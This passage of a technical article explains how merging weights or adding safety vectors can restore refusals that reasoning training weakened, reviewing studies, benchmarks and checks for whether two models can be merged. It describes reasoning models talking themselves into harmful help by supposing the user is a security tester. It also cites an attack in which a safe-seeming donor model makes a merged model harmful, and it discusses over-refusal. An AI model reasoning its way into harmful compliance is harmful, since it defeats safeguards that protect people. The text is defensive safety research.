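# Restoring safety to reasoning-trained language models by merging weights and adding safety vectors

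## What reasoning training does to refusals, and what a weight repair attempts

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine the text it produces in response to a prompt. Developers set the weights by training the model in stages, and at the end of each stage they save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints of the same architecture have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so anyone with both files can average them, or subtract one from the other and add the difference to a third. Model merging means computing one set of weights from two or more trained models without further training.

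Many reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often comply with harmful requests that their predecessors refused. Merging might restore those refusals with little compute, through arithmetic on the finished weights.

### How a reasoning model comes about

Pretraining on a large body of text yields a base model, with weights θ_B. A base model continues text fluently, and will often continue a harmful request with harmful help. The developers of the OLMo 3 family released checkpoints from several stages of training, so the stages can be compared. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful assistance on 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of prompts that a model ought to refuse. The finished instruction-following version did so on 3.9%.

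Safety alignment is the training meant to produce this change. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or let it write its own answers and reward it for refusing. The result is a safety-aligned model, θ_S.

Reasoning training often starts from θ_S and yields the reasoning model, θ_R. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a rule can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and training makes the attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Either way, it learns to produce a reasoning trace, the text before the final answer. The training material usually contains nothing harmful.

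The difference between a model's weights after and before a stage of training is a task vector. So θ_R − θ_S holds everything that reasoning training changed, wanted and unwanted alike, and θ_S − θ_B holds the changes from the stage in which the model learned to refuse, along with whatever else it learned at the time. (Papers on reasoning models often write "base model" for θ_S, because that is where their own training began. In what follows, the model before reasoning training is the predecessor.)

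### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much reasoning training reduces a model's safety and how much training the safety back in reduces its reasoning ability. They tested three published reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all descended from the same Qwen instruction-tuned model. They focused on s1.1-32B, which learned to reason by imitating a small set of worked solutions. To measure safety, they sent each model 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and had an automated moderation model label the answers. Their "harmful score" is an unsafe rate, the share of answers labelled harmful. They measured reasoning with AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500.

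They then safety-trained the reasoning models, updating all the weights over five passes through 1,000 examples. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every harmful question is followed by the same one-line reasoning trace ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. SafeChain, from earlier work by another group, has long traces with reasoning about each request before the refusal.

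| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor (Qwen-32B-instruct) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

Reasoning training raised average accuracy by 22.64 points and the unsafe rate from 16.70 to 60.40. DirectRefusal then brought the unsafe rate almost to zero, but it lowered accuracy by 30.91 points, more than reasoning training had added. The repaired model scored below its predecessor on all three benchmarks, so a developer would have done better to skip reasoning training and release the predecessor with some extra refusal training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but it left the unsafe rate at 30.80, nearly twice the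 predecessor's. Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy the safety tax.

Results for the other two models show that the loss of reasoning accuracy depends a good deal on the match between model and data. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA by only 1.01 points, but it also lowered the unsafe rate only from 50.70 to 42.10. Huang and colleagues suspect that the GPQA loss was small because another DeepSeek-R1 model had generated the SafeChain traces. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA by 8.08 points and raised the unsafe rate from 29.50 to 30.50. DirectRefusal cut the unsafe rate sharply in both models but lowered GPQA by about 15 points in each.

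AIME24 has 30 problems, so the ten-point fall under SafeChain amounts to three questions. All the safety training was supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning would reduce reasoning as much. They did not measure over-refusal, so a model that scores 0.80 could also be refusing harmless questions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists several later datasets and methods that aim to preserve reasoning. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, STAR-1, on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. The unsafe rate on StrongReject prompts fell from 37.3% to 0.3% with no loss on MATH500, but over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 25.2%. The safety tax is best read as an early measure of the reasoning loss that a weight repair tries to avoid.

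### How general the loss is

Reasoning training does not weaken refusals in every model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained several instruction-tuned models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The share of harmful requests fulfilled roughly doubled in Qwen2.5-3B (10.00% to 20.33%) and Qwen2.5-7B (13.33% to 25.33%), while reasoning scores held roughly steady. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B did not show this combination of greater harmfulness and steady reasoning. Ministral got substantially worse at reasoning without becoming more harmful on the same test. It therefore makes sense to test whether training has weakened a model's refusals before attempting a repair.

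Changes to the weights don't explain the whole loss of safety. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns the reasoning trace on or off, and Latif and colleagues used it to compare the two modes of a single checkpoint, with the weights fixed. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes they tried, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion one. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and attributes the cause to the structure of the reasoning itself, which it alters with 1,000 training examples. If this is right, a merge that brings back old weights helps only to the extent that it also changes how the model reasons about a harmful request.

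### Suppressed rather than erased

A small repair might be enough if the model can still recognize harmful requests after reasoning training but fails to refuse them. If the training erased that ability, a repair would have to restore it, which would presumably take longer.

The evidence suggests that models can still recognise harmful requests after reasoning training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested reasoning models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained by distillation, reinforcement learning or both. The models correctly classified StrongReject prompts as unsafe 95–99% of the time, but when asked to carry out the same requests, they gave harmful answers in 60–95% of cases, compared with under 5% for their predecessors. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, a low threshold that will have raised these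 figures. The reasoning traces show one way this happens. For example, a model notes that stealing customers' card details is illegal, then supposes that the user is a security professional testing defences, and helps. Such reasoning accompanied 20–60% of the successful attacks, so it is only a partial explanation.

Other researchers look inside the model. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the model will refuse, from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information about that property, though the model may not use it.

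Zhu and colleagues trained two such probes on the Qwen2.5 models that had lost safety. One, which separated harmful from harmless requests, still reached 0.98 accuracy after reasoning training. The other, which predicted whether the model would refuse, fell to the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. The models still fulfilled only a fifth to a quarter of the harmful requests, but a linear probe could no longer predict which requests they would refuse. The team also compared the direction in the hidden states that separates good reasoning from bad with the direction that separates refusal from compliance. The two directions were consistently but weakly opposed in the middle and later layers, with an average cosine magnitude of about 0.13. This is mildly encouraging for a repair, because most of what reasoning training changes lies outside the safety direction.

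### Where the signal drops

Two studies try to pin down the point at which recognition fails to become refusal, and they name opposite ends of the reasoning trace.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, locate the failure to refuse at the end of the reasoning trace. They examined about ten reasoning models, among them the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillations, QwQ, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking. They trained a probe to separate refused prompts from answered ones using the last layer's hidden state at the final token before the answer, then ran it along the entire trace. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, levelled off at about the level seen in well-aligned models, and dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that ends the reasoning and begins the answer. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which are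 safer, showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues traced the fall to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. They acknowledge that this may damage other abilities, and they limited how many heads they switched off because switching off many can make the output collapse.

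The probe may have learned partly to detect harmfulness, because its refusal examples were all responses to harmful prompts and its non-refusal examples were all responses to harmless ones. If so, the plateau shows recognition of harm more than a tendency to refuse.

Yang and colleagues locate the failure at the start of the response. They compared three DeepSeek-R1 distillations, of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each with an instruction-tuned model from the same family. They switched off the attention heads that matter most for refusal in the instruction-tuned model and used the resulting shifts in its hidden states, rather than a trained probe, to get a refusal direction for every layer. They then measured how strongly each model's hidden states pointed along those directions, token by token. While reading a harmful prompt, the reasoning model remained partly in line with its counterpart.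 At the first generated token, its refusal signal fell sharply while the counterpart's stayed high. Relative to the average size of the signal, the gap widened by 189% for the 8-billion model, 100% for the 14-billion and only 20% for the 7-billion. The 7-billion pair is also the worst matched, because its reasoning model descends from a mathematics variant of Qwen2.5 and not from the general model it was compared with.

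The intervention is more persuasive evidence. Forcing the response to start with the word "Safety" cut the rate of harmful answers on StrongReject from 49.20% to 20.13% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.38% to 4.47% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Without this prefix, both models nearly always open with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. The 8-billion model's signal also dips at the first token on harmless prompts, so some of the drop may come from starting to reason. A repair that removed the drop entirely might therefore interfere with reasoning too.

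Both teams examined the same 7- and 8-billion-parameter distilled models, so a difference in models cannot fully explain their disagreement. They also used different measurements. One team fitted a probe to the last layer at the end of the trace, while the other averaged over all layers along directions taken from a different model. Both sets of measurements would be consistent with a signal that dips at the first token, recovers during the trace and falls again before the answer, but neither team tested for that pattern.

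Later work tends to support the early account. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found in four other reasoning models that a probe on the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%. Once a fifth of the trace was written, the outcome rarely changed. This is hard to reconcile with a decision made in the last few tokens. But two of the four models were Phi-4-Reasoning and a Qwen3 model, from families in which Yin and colleagues saw hardly any late drop.

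For weight repair, the most useful result is probably a modest one from Yang and colleagues. Refusal directions taken from the instruction-tuned models still worked inside the reasoning models. Pushing the 8-billion-parameter model's hidden states along these directions lowered its rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 45% to 21%, and pushing the other way raised it to 75%. The refusal mechanism still seems to be present and to respond to small pushes. But all of these interventions act on hidden states or on the opening words while the model is running. Neither the late-drop study nor the early-drop study merged any weights, so their results make merging reasonable to try but don't show that it restores the signal.

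There are two basic kinds of weight repair. Interpolation takes a weighted average of the reasoning model's weights, θ_R, and those of its safety-aligned predecessor, θ_S, giving (1−α)θ_R + αθ_S, where α is the predecessor's share. The second kind keeps θ_R at full strength and adds a multiple λ of a safety vector v, a weight difference meant to encode refusal, giving θ_R + λv.

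## Checking that the two models can be merged

Interpolating two models, or adding a safety vector to one of them, combines weights position by position, so the result makes sense only if the weights at each position serve the same function in both models. A developer can check much of this before merging. The first checks compare files and take minutes. The last one tests the safety donor, the model that supplies the refusals.

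### Shapes and tokens

A model's weights are stored in named arrays called tensors. Every tensor in θ_R needs a counterpart in the donor with the same name and shape, so the two models must have the same number of layers, hidden-state width and vocabulary size. A Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size fail this check. The configuration files also need to be compared, because models with matching tensor shapes can still differ in settings outside the weights, such as the constant used to encode token positions.

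A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, which is also its row in the model's embedding table. If the two models' tokenizers number tokens differently, averaging the models' weights blends the embeddings of unrelated tokens. Differences are most likely in special tokens, such as the markers that open a user's turn or a reasoning trace, because developers of reasoning models add or repurpose them. DeepSeek says in R1's model card that it slightly changed the configurations and tokenizers of its distilled models. A simple test is to run both tokenizers on the same text, including the chat formatting, and compare the token numbers.

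Even when the numbers match, the donor may never have learned to write the marker that opens a trace. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) averaged two reasoning models with non-reasoning relatives and counted the responses that contained this marker. With a donor share α of 0.3, the marker appeared in all responses from the merged Qwen3-4B model and in 79% from the merged DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. At 0.5 the figures were 64% and 18%, and at 0.7 neither model wrote the marker. A merge with a large donor share may therefore look safer partly because it has stopped reasoning.

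### Lineage

Model names are a poor guide to what a model was built from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, was built from a mathematics variant of Qwen, which its name doesn't indicate. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) gives the origins of that model and of the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation.

| Reasoning model | Starting checkpoint | Safety-aligned predecessor? | Source |
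|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | No | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | No | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | No | DeepSeek's model card |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes | DeepSeek's model card |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | Huang and colleagues |

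Only the last two models were trained from a safety-aligned model. Huang and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation with the instruction-tuned model, but the distillation's model card lists the base model as the starting point. The merged weights (1−α)θ_R + αθ_S equal θ_S + (1−α)(θ_R − θ_S). When the reasoning model was trained from the safety-aligned one, θ_R − θ_S is the change made by reasoning training, so merging undoes a fraction α of that change.

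The other three models have no predecessor that was trained to refuse. DeepSeek fine-tuned the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on about 800,000 samples written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained the large R1 model using reinforcement learning with a safety reward based on 106,000 labelled prompts, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for the distilled models. Any refusals from these models probably come from imitating R1. Strictly speaking, a merge would add safety behaviour to them rather than restore it.

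### When there is no safety-aligned predecessor

The checkpoint that the model came from is the closest match in weights, but it makes a bad donor if it is a base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) covers the reverse case, in which instruction-tuned models are moved back towards their own bases. As the base's share grew, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B scored lower on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, and levelled off near the base models' own scores of roughly 43–60%. These were not long-reasoning models, but the same lesson applies that close ancestry does not improve safety if the ancestor is unsafe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) add some evidence from hidden states in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They taught instruction-tuned models to reason about safety by imitating reasoning models, and the unsafe answers that remained had hidden states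 closer to those of the original model than the safe answers did.

A better donor is usually a sibling, an instruction-tuned model that grew from the same base. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation that means Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The interpolation then becomes

θ_B + (1−α)(θ_R − θ_B) + α(θ_S − θ_B),

which shrinks the reasoning update and adds part of the whole instruction-tuning update, not only the refusals. Adding λ(θ_S − θ_B) to θ_R leaves the reasoning update at full size.

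Finding a donor for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation is harder. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained from the general base, while the distillation was trained from the mathematics base, which Qwen's developers made by pretraining the general base further. Their common ancestor is therefore one long training stage further back. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is more closely related, but it is specialized for mathematics, and its refusals need testing before anyone relies on them. If neither works, a developer can make a donor by fine-tuning a copy of the reasoning model on refusals, though this loses some of the compute savings that made merging attractive.

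A sibling's way of refusing may also not carry over to the merged model. An ordinary chat model refuses in the first words of its answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation, the first sentence of the trace largely determined whether the model complied with some prompts. They fixed that sentence, sampled 15 completions, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. For a request about identity theft, compliance averaged 0.98 when the trace opened with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, and 0.00 when it opened with "someone is asking me" how to do it. The same openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation. A donor that never writes traces hasn't been trained to choose between such openings, so its refusals could be present in the merged weights and still have little effect.

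### Linear mode connectivity

A shared starting checkpoint matters because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that shuffling a layer's hidden units and rearranging the neighbouring matrices to match leaves the network's output unchanged. A simple network with m hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^m equivalent arrangements. Two models trained from scratch end up in unrelated arrangements, so averaging their weights mixes units that do different things. Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint mostly keeps each unit in its role. Crisostomi (2026) therefore treats the two cases separately in *Model Merging* and aligns the units first when the starting weights differ.

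Researchers describe a successful line between two models as linear mode connectivity. Write 𝓛(θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts some set of test data, averaged over the examples. Two models are linearly connected if, for every α from 0 to 1,

𝓛((1−α)θ_R + αθ_S) ≤ max(𝓛(θ_R), 𝓛(θ_S)) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, no mixture does much worse than the worse of the two originals. If some mixture does, the excess is the loss barrier.

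Song and Zheng also give a bound for the equal mixture:

𝓛(½θ_R + ½θ_S) − ½(𝓛(θ_R) + 𝓛(θ_S)) ≤ (K/8)‖θ_R − θ_S‖².

K limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and ‖θ_R − θ_S‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. Shared ancestry affects the bound only through this distance, since models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tend to have closer weights. Nobody knows K for a large language model, and if it is large, the bound allows almost any loss.

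### Does common ancestry guarantee a connection?

Yang, Si and colleagues offer what looks like a guarantee. Their Proposition 1 holds that an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same base are linearly connected. The proof has three steps:

1. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. (The paper presents this as a theorem and credits it to earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues.)
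2. Since both models lie in the basin, the straight line between them stays inside it, "assuming" that the basin is "approximately convex" nearby.
3. Instruction-tuned and reasoning models share a base, so the result applies to them.

The second step assumes what the proposition is meant to prove. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is essentially linear connectivity. A connected region need not be convex; a crescent, for example, is connected, but the straight line between its tips runs outside it.

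The first step is also weaker than it looks. Earlier evidence for a shared basin came from image classification, and Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found counterexamples in text in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They compared classifiers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint of BERT, a small language model from 2018, varying only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. On three tasks, the models fell into clusters. Models within a cluster were connected, but there were large loss barriers between clusters. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster relied on shared words regardless of order, while the other used syntax. Models deep inside a cluster moved further into it as training went on.

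This refutes a general rule that common ancestry ensures connectivity. It is weaker evidence about current reasoning models, which are far larger, generate text and don't start with a randomly initialized final layer.

*System 1&2 Synergy* takes a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models' weights in every layer as showing linear connectivity, but cosine similarity does not measure loss along the line between the models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their size, so almost any fine-tuned pair would score about as high. The paper's accuracy measurements along the line are better evidence. For the Qwen3-4B pair, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 78.4% for the instruction-tuned model to 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9% as α fell to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, then ended at 88.2% for the reasoning model. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, it rose from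 34.6% through 52.0%, 57.6% and 66.2% to 67.3%. Neither average shows a barrier at the tested points. The donor in the second pair was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, so that pair's mathematics results are not evidence that the same merge would restore refusals.

### What low loss says about refusals

A low loss on ordinary text or mathematics is very little evidence that a merged model is still safe. Suppose one test example in a thousand is a harmful request, and a merge raises the loss on those examples by 3. The average rises by only 0.003, which an ordinary tolerance would hide. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, arguing that standard merges can keep the loss low while damaging alignment.

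Measuring the loss on refusals alone helps, but a merge exactly as unsafe as the unrepaired model would still pass. The definition of linear connectivity compares a mixture with the worse of the two models, which on refusals is normally θ_R. Linear connectivity therefore rules out a certain kind of breakdown but doesn't guarantee that merging improves safety.

Models that differ enough in safety to be worth merging may also be harder to merge. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes image classifiers trained on pictures with an artificial cue, such as a coloured box. Models that responded differently when the cue or the picture was random were not joined by a straight line of low loss. Developers merge a reasoning model with a safety donor because the two respond differently to harmful requests. If the image result carried over to language models, which is far from certain, a loss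 barrier would be most likely on those requests.

So it is better to test models along the line between the two sets of weights than to infer from shared ancestry that they can be merged. A developer can build mixtures at, say, α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and measure the loss separately on reasoning problems with worked solutions and on harmful requests paired with refusals. Reading a few complete answers also helps, because some merged 7-billion-parameter reasoning models have produced incoherent or empty text, a failure called output collapse.

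### Measuring the two updates

The next check compares the safety update, u, with the reasoning update, v. If the two models are siblings, u = θ_S − θ_B and v = θ_R − θ_B. If the safety model is a true predecessor of the reasoning model, v should be θ_R − θ_S, because reasoning training started at θ_S.

The norm of an update is its length, and the cosine measures how far two updates point the same way:

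‖u‖ = √(Σ uᵢ²),  cos(u, v) = (Σ uᵢvᵢ) / (‖u‖‖v‖).

The calculation is easy even for a large model. A script can load the checkpoints in 32-bit precision, so that rounding doesn't obscure small differences, and go through the tensors one at a time. For each tensor, it subtracts the starting weights and adds to running totals of uᵢ², vᵢ² and uᵢvᵢ. It should also keep separate totals for each layer, since agreement in one layer can offset conflict in another. For siblings, the same totals give the distance in Song and Zheng's bound, because ‖θ_S − θ_R‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2Σuᵢvᵢ.

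A clearly negative cosine means the two stages of training pushed the weights in opposite directions, so each update partly cancels the other. A clearly positive cosine means the updates overlap, so adding a full safety vector may overshoot. The norms show which update is likely to dominate at a given α or λ. None of these numbers has an established threshold.

A cosine near zero does not show that the two behaviours will stay separate, because random directions in a high-dimensional space would give the same result. In n dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of around 1/√n, which is about 0.00003 for a billion weights.

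Two updates at right angles to each other can still interact, because a network multiplies the effects of its weights. For example, an output might be the product of two weights that both start at 1. If one update adds 1 to the first weight and the other adds 1 to the second, the cosine between the updates is zero. Each update alone raises the output by 1, but together they raise it by 3 rather than 2.

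*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes merges that mostly preserved one model's skill but lost the other's. The team fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model without long reasoning. They trained one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, which it did with 77.0% accuracy, and the other to refuse adversarial harmful prompts, of which it refused 88.0%. The cosine between the two updates was 0.011. The team then merged the versions in equal shares by four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81.1–85.3% of the adversarial prompts, but their accuracy on harm levels was 12.9% at best, below the 25% expected from guessing. The team suspects this happened mainly because the refusal update was four to five times as long as the other in every layer.

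In the same experiment, the cosine similarity between each fine-tuned model's full weights and the starting model's was above 0.99987 in every layer, so this pair would have passed the 0.99 test from *System 1&2 Synergy*.

### The donor's own safety

All of these checks concern fit. A donor can fit perfectly and still be unsafe.

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular ways of merging expert models and found that the merged models inherited misalignment along with expertise. To prevent this, they generated synthetic safety data and data from the experts' own fields, and used both in the merging process. They report that the resulting models did well on both expertise and alignment. The work predates the spread of open long-reasoning models, so it establishes a risk for ordinary merges but doesn't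 show how large that risk is when merging reasoning-trained models.

A safety repair deliberately includes an unsafe model, the reasoning model θ_R, so the donor has to be safe enough to outweigh it. To check this, the donor should be tested on the same harmful prompts as θ_R, with the same judge and sampling settings. An "Instruct" label is not enough evidence of safety. The Instruct predecessor of s1.1-32B answered about one harmful prompt in six, and a merge towards it is unlikely to be much safer.

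Later work has tried to build protection into the merge itself. Roy and colleagues start from an aligned model and penalize changes in the directions that matter most for its alignment. They report better alignment than several earlier methods across five model families, none of which are long-reasoning models. One of their main measures is also part of what the method optimizes, so their toxicity and judge scores are stronger evidence. Passing safety tests doesn't prove that a donor model from an unknown publisher is safe to merge, since *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents an attack in which a model behaves safely alone but makes the merged model harmful.

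The donor also needs to be tested on harmless requests, because over-refusal can carry over to the merged model. The refusal-trained Gemma in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment answered only 73.8% of harmless prompts, against 92.9% for the model it started from. The merged models answered between 72.9% and 81.0%, even though the other model in each merge answered all of them.

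## Averaging the reasoning model with its safety-aligned predecessor

Interpolation is the simplest way to restore safety by changing the weights. Each tensor in the new checkpoint is (1−α)θ_R + αθ_S, where θ_R comes from the reasoning model and θ_S is the matching tensor from the safety-aligned model. The developer chooses only α, but the effect of a given α depends on the checkpoint from which reasoning training started.

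### What the average shrinks

If θ_S is a true predecessor, the average equals θ_S + (1−α)(θ_R − θ_S), so it keeps all of the earlier safety training and shrinks only the reasoning update. With α = 0.3, every change in that update shrinks to 70% of its size, including both the changes that help with mathematics and those that weakened refusals.

If the reasoning model θ_R and the safety-aligned model θ_S were both trained from the same base model θ_B, their average is θ_B + (1−α)(θ_R − θ_B) + α(θ_S − θ_B), which shrinks both updates. With α = 0.3, the merged model has 70% of the reasoning update and 30% of the safety update. Because the two shares always add up to 1, no choice of α keeps both updates in full.

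A hypothetical model with two weights shows why it matters whether the reasoning model was trained from the safety-aligned model. The first weight controls reasoning and the second controls safety. The base model is at θ_B = (0, 0) and the safety-aligned model is at θ_S = (0, 2). If reasoning training starts from θ_S and ends at θ_R = (3, 1), it adds 3 to reasoning and takes 1 from safety. An equal average of θ_S and θ_R gives (1.5, 1.5), which restores half of the lost safety but gives up half of the reasoning. If reasoning training instead starts from θ_B and ends at θ_R = (3, 0), the reasoning model has no safety training, and averaging it equally with θ_S gives (1.5, 1), with the same reasoning but less safety.

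| α | Average with predecessor | Average with sibling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 0.25 | (2.25, 1.25) | (2.25, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 1.75) | (0.75, 1.5) |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

To bring the safety weight up to 1.5, the sibling average needs α = 0.75, which leaves only a quarter of the reasoning weight.

Real models don't have separate weights for reasoning and safety, and their behaviour need not change linearly with the weights. Suppose the imaginary model solves hard problems only when its first weight is at least 2, and refuses harmful requests only when its second is at least 1.2. The average with the predecessor then solves hard problems up to α = 0.33 and refuses harmful requests from α = 0.2, so it does both for any α between those values. But if refusing takes a safety weight of 1.4, refusals begin only at α = 0.4, where the model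 can no longer solve hard problems, so no average does both. A developer can't tell from the formula which case applies to a real pair of models.

### Evidence from ordinary fine-tuned models

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024; published in Findings of EMNLP 2025) tested averages with a true predecessor, although not on long-reasoning models. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on each of four harmless tasks: step-by-step reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which restrict each weight update to a product of two thin matrices, so that it changes each layer in only a few directions. They repeated every run with three random seeds and averaged each fine-tuned model with the model it started from. In their formula λ is the fine-tuned model's share, so α = 1−λ. They tested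 α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

The safety evaluation used 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI, and WildGuard, an automated classifier, labeled the answers. The effects were mostly larger on HEx-PHI. The table gives the unsafe rate on that set, in percent, for the fine-tuned model and then for the averaged model. The original model's rate is in the column heading.

| Task | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (1.22) | Gemma-2-2B-It (0.00) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (9.09) |
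|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.41 → 6.38 | 0.51 → 0.00 | 17.88 → 12.32 |
| Medical advice | 38.85 → 4.06 | 1.92 → 1.21 | 12.42 → 11.11 |
| Code | 11.67 → 4.27 | 5.76 → 3.03 | 7.98 → 7.88 |
| Tool use | 3.45 → 2.44 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 8.08 → 9.39 |

Averaging lowered the unsafe rate in ten of the twelve cases. Task scores rose in nine cases and fell by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the other three. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the Llama model scored 61.30% originally, 67.84% after fine-tuning and 69.23% after averaging. The averaged model could not have outscored both of the models it combined if scores changed linearly with the weights.

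The two cases where the unsafe rate rose are less worrying than they look. Gemma went from about one harmful answer in 990 to two. Fine-tuning on tool use had not made Qwen less safe, so there was no lost safety to restore.

The repair was only partial, though. The averaged Llama models still gave harmful answers two to five times as often as the original. This ratio was highest on the reasoning task, the closest of the four to reasoning training. Even that task was very different from it, since the models saw only about 4,000 short worked answers, a tiny fraction of the number DeepSeek used for its distillations. Farn and colleagues also tested only plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and did not measure over-refusal.

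Averaging seems to restore the predecessor's behaviour in general, as the formula suggests. Fine-tuning had also made the Llama model worse at following explicit instructions about format and length, and averaging restored most of that ability. Safety recovered unevenly across types of harm, and averaging didn't help at all in some HEx-PHI categories.

Farn and colleagues chose each α by its score on the task's validation data. In *A Study on Methods for Mitigating Safety Degradation Caused by Fine-Tuning*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Farn (2025) states that the choice used no safety data. Both works mark the chosen averaged models on graphs but don't list the values of α.

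Choosing an average by task score alone leaves its safety largely to chance. The team also tried spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. For the Llama medical model, the selected SLERP average had a slightly better task score than the selected linear one (0.5789 against 0.5738), but its unsafe rate was 24.26% against 4.06%. An arc and a straight line nearly coincide when two models are this close together, so the unsafe rates probably differed because the task scores led to different values of α. Testing the averages on a few hundred harmful prompts would have exposed the difference without any training.

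### What averaging does to long reasoning

Reasoning training can move a model's weights much further than ordinary fine-tuning does. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between the instruct and thinking versions of two Qwen3 models, as a percentage of the length of the instruct model's weight vector. The distance was 7.9% for the 4-billion-parameter pair and 3.8% for the 30-billion-parameter pair. It was only about 0.5% and 0.6% for two pairs of ordinary fine-tuned models that others had merged successfully.

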